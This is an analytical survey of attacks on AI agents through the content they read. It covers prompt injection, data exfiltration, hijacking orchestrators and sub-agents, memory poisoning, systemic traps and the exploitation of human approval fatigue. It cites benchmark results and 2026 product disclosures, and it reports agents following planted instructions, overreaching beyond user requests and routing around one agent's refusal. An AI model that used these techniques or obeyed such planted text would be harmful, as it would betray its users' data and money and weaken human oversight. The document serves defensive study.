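Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, define a "mecha-nudge" as a change in presentation that systematically influences agents without making the choice materially worse for people, regardless of intent. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over listings on the marketplace Etsy, then measured how much a listing's text helped another model predict the decision. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this measure rose by 0.143 bits out of a possible 0.355, while a survey found no clear change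 for people. However, because the measure tracks how predictable the agent's decision is, it also rises when text makes a bad product easier to reject. Some of the increase could come from better descriptions, and the study doesn't establish what the sellers intended.

None of the three tests works alone, but they can be combined. Misleading content is a trap if someone designs it to lead an agent to a conclusion that the user would reject if they knew the relevant facts. The honest advertisement isn't a trap, even if an agent gives it too much weight. The slanted review is a trap only if its author wrote it to mislead agents. The fake review and the forged price are traps if their creators were targeting agents. Otherwise, they are frauds aimed at people that also deceive agents.

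This distinction matters for assigning blame, but much less for protecting the user, who loses the same $20 to a forged price no matter whom it was meant for. A defender can compare the agent's choices with and without the influence, as CAVEAT does, without knowing the motive behind it.

The remedies also depend more on the content than on the author's purpose. Ordinary code can catch the forged price by comparing the final charge with the listed one. A slanted review is much less misleading when the agent also reads genuine reviews from other customers. The fake review is the hardest to deal with, because the agent needs evidence from outside the shop, which may not exist for a $40 lamp.

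## Attacks on action: content that makes the agent misuse its access

A behavioural control trap makes an agent use its tools or access for the attacker, for example to forward the user's email or change a delivery address. The category is defined by the result, an act that the user did not authorise. By contrast, an agent that believes a fake review may buy the wrong lamp, but it is still doing the job its user gave it.

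Franklin and colleagues describe three kinds of attack on action. One is the embedded jailbreak, discussed earlier. Data exfiltration traps make the agent send private information to someone not entitled to it, and sub-agent spawning traps make it put other agents to work for the attacker.

### Stealing data through an agent

A trap can steal data through an agent if three conditions hold:

1. The agent reads content that an attacker can write.
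2. The agent can read the user's private data.
3. The agent has some way to send information out.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security firm's monthly digest, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for this combination.

Suppose the agent buying the lamp can also read its user's mailbox. The user has allowed it to read email and to fill in forms on shopping sites, but has never agreed to let it copy emails into those forms. Software that checks each permission separately will allow both steps, so a dishonest seller can make the agent a confused deputy by tricking it into submitting the user's emails through a form.

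Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft, but the third is hard to remove from an agent that browses. An agent that can only open pages can still send data by including it in the web address it requests. A proof of concept in Adversa AI's July 2026 digest extracted personal details from Claude's memory of a user this way, without running any code.

The second condition is hard to remove when the task requires private data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested an agent that handled a user's banking in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. In the main attack, the planted message addressed the model by name and claimed to come from the user. Franklin and colleagues put the average success rate at about 20%, with agents emailing account details, addresses and other personal information to the attacker. Limiting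 this agent to the data it needed for its task would still have left that data exposed.

### Agents that direct other agents

In some systems, an orchestrator agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own tools. Franklin and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a page or file to get an orchestrator to create a new sub-agent with instructions the attacker wrote. In their example, an agent managing a software project finds a request to set up a "critic" to review some code, along with the critic's instructions. The new agent has the privileges of the system that created it and could vote to approve malicious code.

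The experiment they cite tested a related attack, in which the orchestrator misdirects existing sub-agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) studied systems where one sub-agent reads web pages or files and another runs programs. The orchestrator directs both and chooses the next step partly based on their status reports and error messages.

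The attacker puts a false report of this kind on a web page. The agent that reads the page passes the report to the orchestrator, which treats it as that agent's own account of its work and calls the agent that can run code. Triedman and colleagues call this "laundering" the attacker's request, because the request arrives as the output of a trusted agent.

In tests of three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, malicious web pages led the systems to run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Previously known injection attacks almost never achieved this in the same systems.

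A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write anything malicious. A second agent then wrote a malicious program, with a comment warning that it was dangerous, and a third agent ran it. Testing each agent separately could therefore miss the danger.

Newer products are also vulnerable to instructions disguised as trusted metadata. Adversa AI's digest lists a July 2026 paper in which researchers demonstrated such attacks on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude in Chrome.

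### WASP: starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that agents began to follow planted instructions in 16–86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. The abstract of the conference version gives the 86% but no number for completed attacks, so a reader could easily mistake the 86% for the share of agents that an attacker fully controlled.

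The benchmark uses working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code. The attacker can do only what an ordinary user could, such as open an issue or write a post, and can't change the page's layout or add pop-ups. The user gives the agent a simple task, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker plants text meant to make the agent do something else, such as delete the project, give a stranger access to it or change the account's email address. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two styles of injection gave 84 tests for each agent.

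A program scored completion by checking the final state of the site, for example whether the project was gone. GPT-4o scored partial success by judging from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the attack had drawn the agent away from the user's task.

| Model and set-up | Began the attack | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning about web content | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
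| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, using its instruction hierarchy | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| o1, builder's instructions in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |
| o1, builder's instructions in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The 86% comes from a single set-up of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. In that set-up, o1 began 72 of the 84 attacks and completed 14. The relationship between the two rates is

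completion rate = share of attacks begun × share of those that the agent finishes.

o1 began 85.7% of the attacks and finished 19.4% of those, or about 17% of all attacks. None of the other models in the table finished more than about a tenth of the attacks it began.

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". When they labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand, it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often clicked on something irrelevant while still trying to achieve the attacker's goal. Even without an attack, the best of these agents completed only 21% of standard GitLab and Reddit tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 2%.

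A more capable agent will probably complete more of the attacks it starts to follow, but it will still be safer if it starts to follow far fewer. This appears to have happened with WASP's original attacks. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) reports that they no longer succeed against recent models, although strengthened versions succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.

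The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Some of WASP's injections stated the attacker's goal openly, while others revealed it only after the agent had followed a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began 26% of the open attacks and 81% of the concealed ones, but completed 7% of the open ones and none of the concealed ones. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that the model's screenshots may not have shown the whole concealed instruction.

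Agents were also more likely to begin an attack when the attacker knew the user's task. When the injection no longer mentioned the user's request, the share of attacks begun fell from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. Both agents had a warning about web content in these tests.

### TRAP: persuasion and a single click

TRAP (Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion), a benchmark from December 2025, tests which forms of persuasion draw an agent away from its task. It uses copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork, with three ordinary tasks for each site, such as checking a calendar event or summarising a restaurant's reviews.

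Each injection combined one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles for persuading people, such as authority, scarcity and social proof, with one of five known methods of manipulating language models. Applying all 35 combinations to the 18 tasks gave 630 tests for each model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to an outside website.

| Model | Clicked | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
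|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

The average was 25%. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* explains that the single-click measure is meant to separate whether an agent is misled from whether it is competent enough to finish an attack. The measure only partly achieves this. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-lowest rate, but it completes 22% of ordinary tasks, so it may often get lost before it has a reason to click.

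Across all six models, messages about what other people had done succeeded in 32% of runs, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%. Among the methods aimed at language models, blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded least often, at 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked through a fake policy notice that seemed to block a restaurant's reviews. When a friendlier message offered a shortcut on a similar task, the same model flagged it to the user as suspicious.

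The form of the injection mattered more than the type of persuasion. In a controlled test on the email site, three models clicked a planted button 46–66% of the time and a planted link 6–9% of the time. In another small test, on a calendar task, changing a few words so that the injection referred to the user's task raised its average success rate from 3% to 19%.

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 83% of the time on average, compared with 39% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. A developer who tests only with attacks that fool weaker models could therefore miss the ones most likely to work across many models.

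Although a click may do no harm by itself, the researchers count it as a security failure because the attacker then controls what the agent sees next. A click is a reasonable warning sign, but counting clicks is closer to WASP's partial score than to its completion score.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Franklin and colleagues cite two higher rates alongside the 20% for banking. One is from a 2025 study by Shapira and colleagues, in which injections that presented malicious commands as helpful guidance for the user's task succeeded more than 80% of the time across five agents. The other is 58–90% for hijacked orchestrators, which is higher than the 45–64% that Triedman and colleagues report for web pages in particular.

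| Test | Agent's access | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Simulated banking and email tools | Personal data sent to the attacker | About 20% on average |
| Task-aligned injections | Browser and operating system | Files, passwords or other secrets sent out | Over 80% |
| Hijacked orchestrators | Sub-agents that read content and run code | Attacker's code run or data stolen | 58–90%, by orchestrator |
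| WASP | Signed-in GitLab or Reddit account | Site left in the state the attacker wanted | 0–17%, by set-up |
| TRAP | Copies of six popular sites | One click on a planted button or link | 13–43%, by model |

The table doesn't show which kinds of agent are easiest to attack, because the tests also differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success. Any of these differences could explain why the orchestrator's rate is roughly three to four and a half times the banking agent's. In WASP, changing only the definition of success lowers o1's rate from 86% to 17%. Using a button instead of a link multiplied the click rate by at least seven in TRAP's controlled test, and mentioning the user's task multiplied it by more than five on the calendar site.

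Attack success rates can vary widely even within a single paper. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, reports that attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without the defence. In a separate test, also without the defence, an attack from WASP succeeded only once.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same attacks. They can't show how often an agent will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often it would meet an attack.

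### The July 2026 disclosures

Security researchers also look for flaws in products that people already use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Adversa AI reports that the entry point was always "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran", but that is true of only some of the month's disclosures.

The flaw in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, fits the definition of an agent trap. Researchers at the security firm Intezer showed that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite one of its settings files and run the attacker's program with the developer's privileges. According to Hyrax (2026), the user had only approved fetching the page. A warning appeared in some cases, but the new settings took effect whatever the user answered. Amazon deployed a fix on 3 April and published its advisory on 22 July.

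Attackers could also exploit two critical flaws in Cursor, another coding tool, through content that the agent read. Text planted in search results or tool output could bypass the sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can access, without the user clicking anything. Adversa AI found a separate flaw in which clicking a link could lead to code running outside the sandbox, and could still reproduce it in build 3.9.8. Hyrax reports that Cursor had addressed one underlying flaw three times in 2026.

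The firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension with access to Claude's website could attack Claude for Chrome by faking the user's click on one of nine built-in tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently.

Manifold reported this flaw on 21 May, along with a second one that could remove the approval step if some future bug exposed it. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed both. It said an earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the fake clicks. It treated the second report as informative only, saying nothing outside the extension could set the option involved. The Hacker News found both flaws in the version updated on 7 July, and there was still no patch on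 14 July. In May, Anthropic had already limited other extensions to the nine tasks, so an attacker could no longer supply their own instructions.

Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but this is a loose use of the term, because the instructions Claude received were Anthropic's own and only the click was fake. The attack worked whichever Claude model the user chose, so training the model to resist planted instructions would not have stopped it.

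In the fourth case, an employee who clicked a single phishing link could unknowingly create a ChatGPT agent inside their organisation. The agent had the employee's access, took orders from the attacker and needed no approvals. The security company Zenity disclosed the flaw in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). OpenAI had fixed it by the time Zenity announced it on 23 July.

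The outcome is very close to the one Franklin and colleagues fear from sub-agent spawning, but the attacker didn't have to mislead an existing agent. The link deceived an employee, and ChatGPT accepted the resulting request as the employee's own. A company that defended its agents only against hostile web pages would still have been vulnerable to this attack.

### A misleading button with no instruction

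Suppose the lamp's page has a button labelled "Check delivery date" that buys a membership with the user's saved card. The page contains no instructions for the agent. In their summary table, Franklin and colleagues describe behavioural control traps as "explicit commands", which would exclude this button. But they also include pop-ups that divert agents in the category, and a pop-up doesn't have to contain a command.

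A behavioural control trap is defined by its result. If the seller designed the button to catch agents, it is such a trap, because it makes the agent spend the user's money without permission. The false label is also semantic manipulation, since it misleads the agent about what the click will do. If the button only opened a page about another lamp, the agent would still be misled but would not have done anything unauthorised.

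Agents can't easily avoid such buttons because they have to click to get anything done, and a label is often their only evidence of what a click will do. Zhang and colleagues exploited this weakness in tests using pop-ups with concealed destinations. *SecureWebArena* (2025) compared several attacks on nine web agents and found that pop-ups succeeded in 77–100% of tests, while instructions planted in the environment succeeded in 0–47%.

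A filter that searches the page for commands would not flag the delivery button. A rule that requires approval for every payment would stop the purchase, as long as the rule was triggered by the charge itself, not the button's label.

### An act the user would have approved

Now suppose planted text makes the agent add a $2 bulb to the order, and the user would have agreed if asked. One could argue that nothing has gone wrong, because the user wanted a working lamp and now has one. Under the formula from Siu and colleagues, an action that serves the user's objective is not a violation, even if the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it.

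However, the agent didn't know that the user would agree. The same text would have led it to add a bulb for someone who already had spares. It is more practical to judge the act by what the user's request covers, including the ordinary choices needed to carry it out. A request to buy a lamp lets the agent pick a delivery option, so it can follow a page's advice to choose the free one. The request doesn't cover a second product, so adding the bulb is unauthorised, even though this user lost nothing by it.

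An agent can meet this standard without interrupting its work to ask about every small extra, which could become tiresome. It can buy the lamp and mention the bulb when it reports back, so the user can decide whether to buy the bulb.

Even real approval may not protect the user. In Claude for Chrome's default mode, a user might approve a request to read their Gmail because they often use that feature, without knowing that another extension had started the task. In Kiro, the user approved only the first step.

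WASP avoids these difficulties by using attacker goals that the user plainly wouldn't want, such as deleting the user's project when they asked for a thumbs-up. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about acts like adding the bulb, which may be easier to induce. StakeBench's purchase attack, for example, worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the user's.

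## Attacks on memory, on groups of agents and on the human supervisor

A hidden instruction or a misleading button usually does harm during the task that led the agent to the page. In the other three categories, the harm can appear later or elsewhere. A cognitive state trap on a page the agent reads today may affect a purchase next month. A systemic trap can involve many agents that never open the page, and a human-in-the-loop trap does harm through the supervisor's decision.

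These traps are hard to detect because the harm happens later or elsewhere. A tester who stops watching when the agent leaves the shop's site will not record it. Franklin and colleagues also warn that an agent's bad output is hard to trace back to the page that caused it, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

### Poisoned sources, memories and examples

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer and add the most relevant passages to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can poison the collection by adding false statements to a shared company wiki, or by publishing a page that the agent's owner later copies into the collection. Franklin and colleagues cite work in which a handful of carefully written documents in a large collection reliably changed the answers to questions the attacker had chosen.

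Stored memories are the agent's own notes about its user and past tasks. To corrupt them, an attacker has to get the agent, or the software that manages its memory, to write a false note.

Models can also learn a task from a few worked examples in the context window, and an attacker can corrupt those examples. One such attack cited in the framework succeeded 95% of the time on average. This type of attack fits the pattern of delayed harm only loosely, because poisoned examples can take effect in the same task and disappear when it ends.

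An attacker can plant text in a document or an agent's memory long before it takes effect. Suppose a lamp shop's page causes an assistant to record that its user buys only one brand of lighting. The note has no effect while the user asks about trains and recipes, but it affects the assistant's response when the user wants a bedside lamp, long after the page has left the context window.

AgentPoison, published in 2024, is an early demonstration of this gap. The attack poisoned an agent's memory and optimised a trigger so that requests containing it made the agent retrieve the poisoned entries. Requests without the trigger worked almost normally. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with a tiny share of the data poisoned. However, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attacks impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the memory or the agent. Someone who can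 only publish a web page has no such access.

### From a document to a later conversation

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attacker with no such access. The attacker controls only a document or page that the user asks an assistant to read, and tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The attack works only if three things happen:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved).

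The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Some were preferences or beliefs, and others were about how the assistant should act, such as where to send the user's files. The table shows how often models that manage their own memory stored the false entry, and how often they used it in a later, related conversation when it was in the context window.

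| Model | Stored: preference or belief | Stored: rule for actions | Used: preference or belief | Used: rule for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |

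A separate retrieval program chose which memories to show the model. It picked the false one in 90–98% of related conversations, but in only 3–18% of unrelated ones. For a false preference in GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates for the three steps gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. Across the models, the researchers' own combined rates in related conversations were 41–74% for preferences and 3–66% for actions, while in unrelated conversations they never exceeded 5%.

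Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the memory at a low rate because it refused to store it. When the researchers stored the memory themselves, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A model has little reason to reject a memory that looks like a user's preference, since memory is meant to help it follow such preferences.

These rates come from an attack that the researchers had optimised by repeated trial. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, worked 79% of the time on DeepSeek, 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also tried the optimised attack on the public websites of three assistants, where it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the attack works on real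 products but don't measure how often a new attempt would succeed.

Companies have already tried to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that asked assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The assistant therefore receives the text labelled as the user's own, as it does when a user pastes a page into a chatbot. All the attempts were promotional. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many of them changed an assistant's memory, and could no longer reproduce some of the effects in its own assistant, Copilot.

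### Protecting what an agent remembers

An obvious defence is to tell the assistant never to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a plain instruction to this effect stopped every attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.5 still stored false preferences at a rate of 94.6%. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut the rate to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and 6.2% on Kimi. After the attacker adapted to it, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%.

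A stricter design would save nothing without the user's consent. This would stop many false entries, but the user would have to review a stream of small notes, and a false one might look harmless. Limiting what an agent remembers also makes it less useful. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were also easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

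An attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory with a true statement. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which a post truthfully states a preference of the publisher's user, and the agent that reads the post stores the preference as belonging to its own user. Fact-checking would not catch the error because the post is true, and neither would recording the source, because the record would correctly name the publisher. The software has to check whose preference it is. A post written without harmful intent could cause the same error.

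### Five ways to exploit a group

Systemic traps depend on agents responding to the same information, or to each other. Franklin and colleagues describe five kinds.

| Kind | How it works | Evidence cited in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | A signal sends many similar agents to the same limited resource at once | Game theory and simulations of simpler learning agents |
| Cascade | One agent's reaction becomes a signal to others, which amplify it | The 2010 Flash Crash; an experiment with a spreading jailbreak |
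| Tacit collusion | A shared public signal helps competing agents coordinate, for example on high prices, without exchanging messages | Studies of pricing algorithms |
| Split content | Harmless-looking fragments from separate sources become harmful when agents combine them | Experiments with triggers split across one model's input |
| Fake identities (Sybil attack) | One attacker poses as many participants to sway a group | False traffic reports in navigation apps; simulated agents swaying a group's answer |

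Similarity between agents makes a group more dangerous than its members. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each have a 0.5% chance of falling for a false price notice. On average 50 will fail, whether or not their failures are linked. If they fail independently, the number will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If they all run the same model and react identically, there is a 99.5% chance that none fails and a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 do. A shop or bank that can absorb 50 bad orders may not survive 10,000. Real agents lie somewhere between fully independent and identical.

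The framework's main analogy for a cascade is the Flash Crash of 2010. One large automated sell order reached a market full of high-speed trading programs, which rapidly traded the assets among themselves. As buyers withdrew, the programs reacted to the same falling prices, and each sale prompted more selling. This happened in fractions of a second, too fast for people to intervene. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a fabricated financial report could set off a similar spiral among AI agents.

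The crash shows that automated systems can amplify a single event, but it is weaker evidence for the trap because the trading programs followed much narrower rules than a language model does, and the framework doesn't present the sell order as an attack. Language models might react more slowly or in more varied ways, or they might react more alike if most agents run on a few models.

The best experimental evidence is for attacks that spread from agent to agent. In a 2024 simulation, researchers placed one manipulated image in the memory of a single agent. The image spread as agents interacted in pairs, until almost all the agents in a large population had lost their safety behaviour. In another experiment, instructions hidden in emails copied themselves from one AI assistant to the next and leaked data along the way. In both experiments, the attack spread without the attacker having to reach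 every agent, but neither reproduced a market crash.

The collusion experiments show that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, but not that an outsider can cause this by planting a signal. The framework's evidence for split content comes from single models, and the paper calls the multi-agent version "more hypothetical". Newer work listed in *Is it my preference?* comes closer to that version. One attack assembles harmless-looking fragments from a social platform into a harmful set of memories, and another contaminates information that a group's members share.

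Repairing one agent at a time may not be enough against such attacks. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that collusion, contagion and cascades need defences at the level of the whole system, and that existing methods largely fail to provide them. A stock exchange, for example, can halt trading without having to make every trader sensible. A shop could similarly limit how many orders it accepts in a minute, whatever the reason for the rush.

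### The person who clicks "approve"

Human-in-the-loop traps exploit two weaknesses in supervision. One is approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The other is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by missing a problem it didn't report. A trap could make an agent send its user many trivial approval requests before a harmful one, or describe a harmful step in a reassuring technical summary.

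There is very little evidence about traps designed to deceive the human supervisor. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which hidden text on a page made AI summarisers repeat ransomware commands as instructions for fixing a computer. This shows that an agent can pass on dangerous instructions, but not how many people would follow them. The other evidence comes from studies of ordinary supervision, in which no attacker was trying to deceive the supervisor.

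Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people supervise a coding agent. As 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, Anthropic replaced one routine permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

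The human testers stopped only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But Anthropic published the study to support making the automated reviewer its default. The testers may also have been less careful because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own.

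People did better in a smaller study, where the requests described each action in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions. They approved a phone call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21%. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome the phone call.

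Another group of participants in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could have banned whole kinds of action, but in 81% of their rules they told the assistant to ask each time. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about.

Attentive people, not only tired ones, miss errors in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the code passed the visible checks, participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded.

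An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, an attacker could benefit from waiting until an agent has completed some tasks correctly.

### What approval can still prevent

Human supervision can help counter manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some web tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. They avoided manipulative designs more often when supervising in 10 of 16 tasks, and less often in two. Participants often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong. But they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs when supervising, because they tended to look only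 at what the agent had selected, which means they may also miss better options on the page.

Experience may change how people supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who stops approving each request by hand may therefore still be paying attention. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure, so software that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat a tired user's approvals as evidence of trust.

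Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them, so adding a human reviewer may become less useful over time. Their position paper draws partly on older research into automation and doesn't measure this loss of skill in people who supervise web agents.

Approval is therefore a weak defence when an agent asks often and describes its actions in technical terms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request didn't make the effect of the action clear.

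An approval request is more useful if it is rare and states the consequence, such as "pay $49 to this shop". Ordinary software should write the request based on the action, because a trap may have influenced the agent's summary. Even then, the user may notice that $49 exceeds a $40 limit, but not that the agent chose the brand because of a false memory.

### Has every type of trap been demonstrated?

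Franklin claimed on X that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder. That goes further than the paper, which calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps "more theoretical" and attacks on the human overseer "largely unexplored".

The two accounts are compatible if "type" means one of the six broad categories and a single demonstration of any part of a category is enough. Memory poisoning easily meets that standard. Systemic traps also meet it, because the spreading image and the fake identities are demonstrations of parts of that category. Human-in-the-loop traps barely meet it, because the ransomware incident demonstrates the agent's part of the attack but doesn't test how the person responds.

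The statement is too strong if it covers every kind of attack in each category. The paper cites no experiment in which a web page made language-model agents crowd a resource or collude on prices. A proof of concept also shows only that an attack can work under some conditions, which may include access that a real attacker lacks, as with AgentPoison. The 2026 tests on public assistants have largely answered that objection for memory attacks. The paper's own wording is still more accurate for market-wide cascades and deliberate approval fatigue.

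## Traps found on the public web, and who sets them

Researchers built most of the traps described so far, but people have also put them on ordinary websites. In 2026, several teams searched for these and found thousands of planted instructions, mostly crude, and almost no evidence that any had caused harm. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away, so some may not count as attacks.

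### A search through 1.2 billion addresses

The largest search, by Khodayari and colleagues, covered about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Having a model read that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers used software to search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions.

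Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as actual injections, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and judged whether the text was an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl (43%) as injections. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, added 3,312, for a total of 15,387. Because the researchers searched those two services for the phrases themselves, only the Common Crawl figure shows how common injections are.

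The team did not manually judge about half of the 15,387. These were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and the team accepted every match there because such phrases have no normal use in a header. A match in a header is therefore good evidence that someone put the text there on purpose, but weaker evidence of danger, since an agent that works from screenshots, HTML or extracted text never receives the headers.

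The total is still a lower bound. The search could find only wording the team had anticipated, and it missed text inside images and most text in other languages. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and a site that shows its trap only to AI agents would have given the archive's crawler a clean page. The method also can't detect a fake review or a false price.

### What the planted text asks for

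The researchers grouped the injections by apparent purpose. An injection could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 58% | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 27% | Don't train on this text or reuse this profile |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 20% | Include a particular word in the reply |
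| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Praise a product or treat this page as the authority |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like protest. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. One version adds that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property, which suggests that its writer was angry about AI training rather than trying to steal. The researchers themselves describe the main setting as a conflict between content owners and automated data collection, where the main targets are scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk). The 58% figure therefore describes the requests in the text and is weak evidence of how many writers wanted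 to harm an agent's user.

Site operators wrote 81% of the prompt injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. This differs from most benchmarks, where the attacker is usually a stranger posting on someone else's site.

Commercial motives are clearest in the reputation group, where 1,040 injections promoted a product or other content and 502 were demands for positive reviews. Another 48 promoted a job candidate to the AI systems that screen applications. Employers set traps too, by putting instructions in application forms to expose candidates who use an agent to fill in the form.

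Only 13 injections tried to extract data, but data theft may not be rare overall, because thieves have good reasons to avoid public pages. An email can target one chosen victim and won't appear in a web archive.

### Copied, hidden and long-lived

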